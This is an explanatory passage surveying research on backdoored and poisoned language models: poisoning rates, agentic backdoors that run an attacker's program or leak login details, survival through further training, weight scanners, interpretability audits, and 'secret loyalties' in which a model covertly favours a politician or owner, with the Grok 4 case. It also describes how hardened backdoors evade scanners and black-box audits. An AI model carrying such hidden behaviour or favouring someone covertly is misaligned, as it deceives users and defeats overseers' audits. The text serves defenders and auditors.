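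Souly and colleagues' result casts doubt on many researchers' assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. But gibberish is an easy behavior to teach, and the biggest commercial models are far larger than 13 billion weights.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more dangerous behavior. They trained models that operate a computer by typing commands, and the backdoor made a model download and run an attacker's program. The poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens of early training text, and all later training was clean. The researchers gave each model 32 tries at every triggered request and counted a success if at least one try produced the harmful command:

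| Model size | Requests with at least one success in 32 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% |

Counting this way makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is, since 92.7% is possible even if only about 8% of single tries succeed. But a widely used model gives the backdoor many chances to work. With a second type of trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of ability, so a benchmark would not have revealed the backdoor. Some attacks still worked when the poison was 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

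### Does further training remove them?

Companies often build products on someone else's published weights. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, started from Kimi K2.5. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a company's own harmless training would remove a backdoor inherited from such weights. The three programming models in the study had a backdoor that made them send out private login details. Before the further training, the backdoor worked every time.

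| Model | After training on good examples | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% |
| 3 billion weights, hardened backdoor | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights, hardened backdoor | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights, hardened backdoor | 37% | 36% |

Training on good examples removed most of the backdoor's effect, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks, did not remove the rest. Much more of the effect remained when the attacker had designed the backdoor to survive training, though it still worked most of the time only in the 7-billion-weight model. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful.

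Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a more extreme result, that anyone can convert a network into one that gives the same answers but that ordinary training doesn't change at all. An auditor who tried to train such a network would soon notice that training had no effect. Specialized training removes backdoors better than ordinary training in some tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that trains the model while disturbing its internal activations, which improved removal even when the trigger was unknown. A user who applies this method still can't tell whether it removed everything, and the resulting weights no longer match the published hash.

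### Scanning the weights for triggers

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, takes advantage of the fact that models memorize some of their training text. Backdoored models seem to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gets the model to produce such text, collects phrases that keep recurring, and adds each candidate phrase $x$ to a set of harmless prompts. It then computes a score, roughly

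$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x),$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weightings. $A$ measures how strongly the rest of the prompt draws on $x$ inside the model. It tends to be low for a trigger, which the model processes almost separately. $H$ is the *entropy*, or randomness, of the model's output. A choice among eight equally likely tokens has an entropy of 3 bits, and a forced choice has none. $D$ measures how likely the model's usual answer still is once $x$ is in the prompt. A low total is suspicious, and the scanner tries out the ten lowest-scoring candidates to see whether the model's behavior changes.

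The researchers tested the method on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. In the fixed-sentence test, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. It also detected 10 of 12 poisoned copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Another method, ICLScan, detected 5 of the 12, even though the researchers supplied the exact behavior to look for.

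These are good results for backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase. The last step also needs a measure of the bad behavior, and the researchers built only two, one for repeated output and one for security holes. Detecting a backdoor that subtly slanted political answers would require another. Microsoft says that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor and recommends it as one defense among several. The scanner needs the model files, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

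A trigger can also be a theme instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model with such a backdoor would reveal it when writing freely. Only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. A scanner that relies on leaked phrases would have found very little to use in those outputs, though the paper did not test Microsoft's full scanner.

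Other methods examine the weights without running the model. Some of them, according to *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), must first be trained on models already labeled as clean or poisoned, which few users have. The method in Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) doesn't need labeled models. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by a fixed calculation on a fine-tuned model's weights, and in successful cases a token from the trigger ranks first. An attacker who knows which scanner people use can prepare for it. In eight models trained to defeat this method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although it still did at some individual places in the network.

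### Looking inside the model and blind audits

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's activations represent. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders, the same kind of tool as in Liu's protocol, to models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to another language when given a harmless trigger. Some of the autoencoders' features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers, and the features that detected a trigger didn't always control the language switch.

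An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can miss a backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined another model that switches languages and found that the trigger's signal passes through the middle layers in a form unrelated to how the model normally represents languages. An auditor who searched those layers for signs of French would have missed the signal.

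A backdoor may be easier to catch as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers, trained on the activations of sleeper-agent models, detected with an AUC above 0.99 when a model was about to misbehave. This didn't require knowing the trigger. The paper warns that the result may not carry over to other model families or to a backdoor trained to evade the classifier. Such a monitor also works only once the trigger has appeared, so it can't show in advance that a model has no backdoor.

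In a *blind audit*, one team trains a model with a hidden objective and another team tries to find it. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that, in a 2025 blind audit, interpretability tools could recover the objective but direct questions failed under realistic conditions. This result is a strong argument for publishing weights, because outsiders can't use interpretability tools on a closed model.

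### Models that secretly favor someone

A model has a *secret loyalty* if someone has deliberately made it serve a particular person, company or state without telling its users. A simple backdoor makes a model perform one fixed action when a fixed trigger appears. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model with a secret loyalty might instead decide when and how to help whoever it serves.

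Lamerton and Roger built a limited version by training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme actions that favored one politician, but only when users had already shown certain views. The behavior appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to cause it, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the right conditions, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

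The researchers then audited the models through conversation alone, using either prepared prompts or an automated auditing program. The prepared prompts never exposed the loyalty when the auditors didn't know which politician the model favored, even if they knew what conditions activated it. Once they knew the name, the best technique worked 17% of the time. The automated program brought out the behavior in 40% to 50% of audits when given all the facts. But it also got similar-looking answers from an untouched 1.5-billion-weight model in 70% of audits, so an auditor relying on it could easily have accused a clean model.

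A language model that reviewed the training data did find the poisoned examples, but users who download only the weights don't have that data. The study didn't test tools that look inside the model, so it shows the limits of questioning a model but not of examining its weights.

People disagree about how worried to be. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers the worst case, in which someone poisons the training data of an advanced system so that the system later helps them seize power. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* objects that teaching a model a goal may take far more data than teaching it to react to a trigger. Lamerton and Roger's results support this. A simple backdoor worked nearly every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while a secret loyalty took much longer to learn and was less reliable.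 Nobody has yet demonstrated a broader loyalty, in which the model chooses when and how to act.

In one suggestive case from July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before it answered some political questions. xAI, which Musk founded, said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. By that account, it wasn't a secret loyalty as researchers define the term, but it shows that a deployed model can favor its owner without anyone announcing it.

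*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have a starting point because a secretly loyal model must favor someone in particular. They can ask the model the same questions about many politicians, companies and countries, and check whether any of them gets special treatment. This seems promising for loyalties that show up often. If a loyalty is active only in narrow circumstances, defenders also have to guess what those circumstances are.

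### What many examiners can add

A user can't currently rule out a backdoor in published weights, but publication lets thousands of people look for one. Because they all have the same file, one person's discovery applies to everyone, and anyone can confirm a working trigger by trying it. The developer can't tell who is testing the weights or give testers a cleaner version.

Having many examiners helps less if they all use the same tools. If each of $k$ examiners had an independent chance $d$ of finding a backdoor, at least one would succeed with probability $1-(1-d)^k$. With $d = 1\%$ and 500 examiners, that is over 99%. But if 500 people run Microsoft's scanner with the same settings, they will mostly miss the same backdoored models. Examiners add more when they try different methods, study different languages and subjects, or have different ideas about who might want to plant a backdoor.

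A clean scan still lowers the probability of a backdoor that the scanner can detect. Suppose one published model in 100 has a backdoor of the kind Microsoft tested, and the scanner catches 87% of them, as it did across both tests. The probability that a model has such a backdoor then falls from 1% to about 0.13% if it passes the scan. A clean scan doesn't change the probability of a backdoor triggered by a theme that the scanner can't detect.

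Examiners can also test published weights again when better methods appear, even if the developer has stopped offering the model. With a closed model, they depend on the developer to keep a copy and give them access to it.
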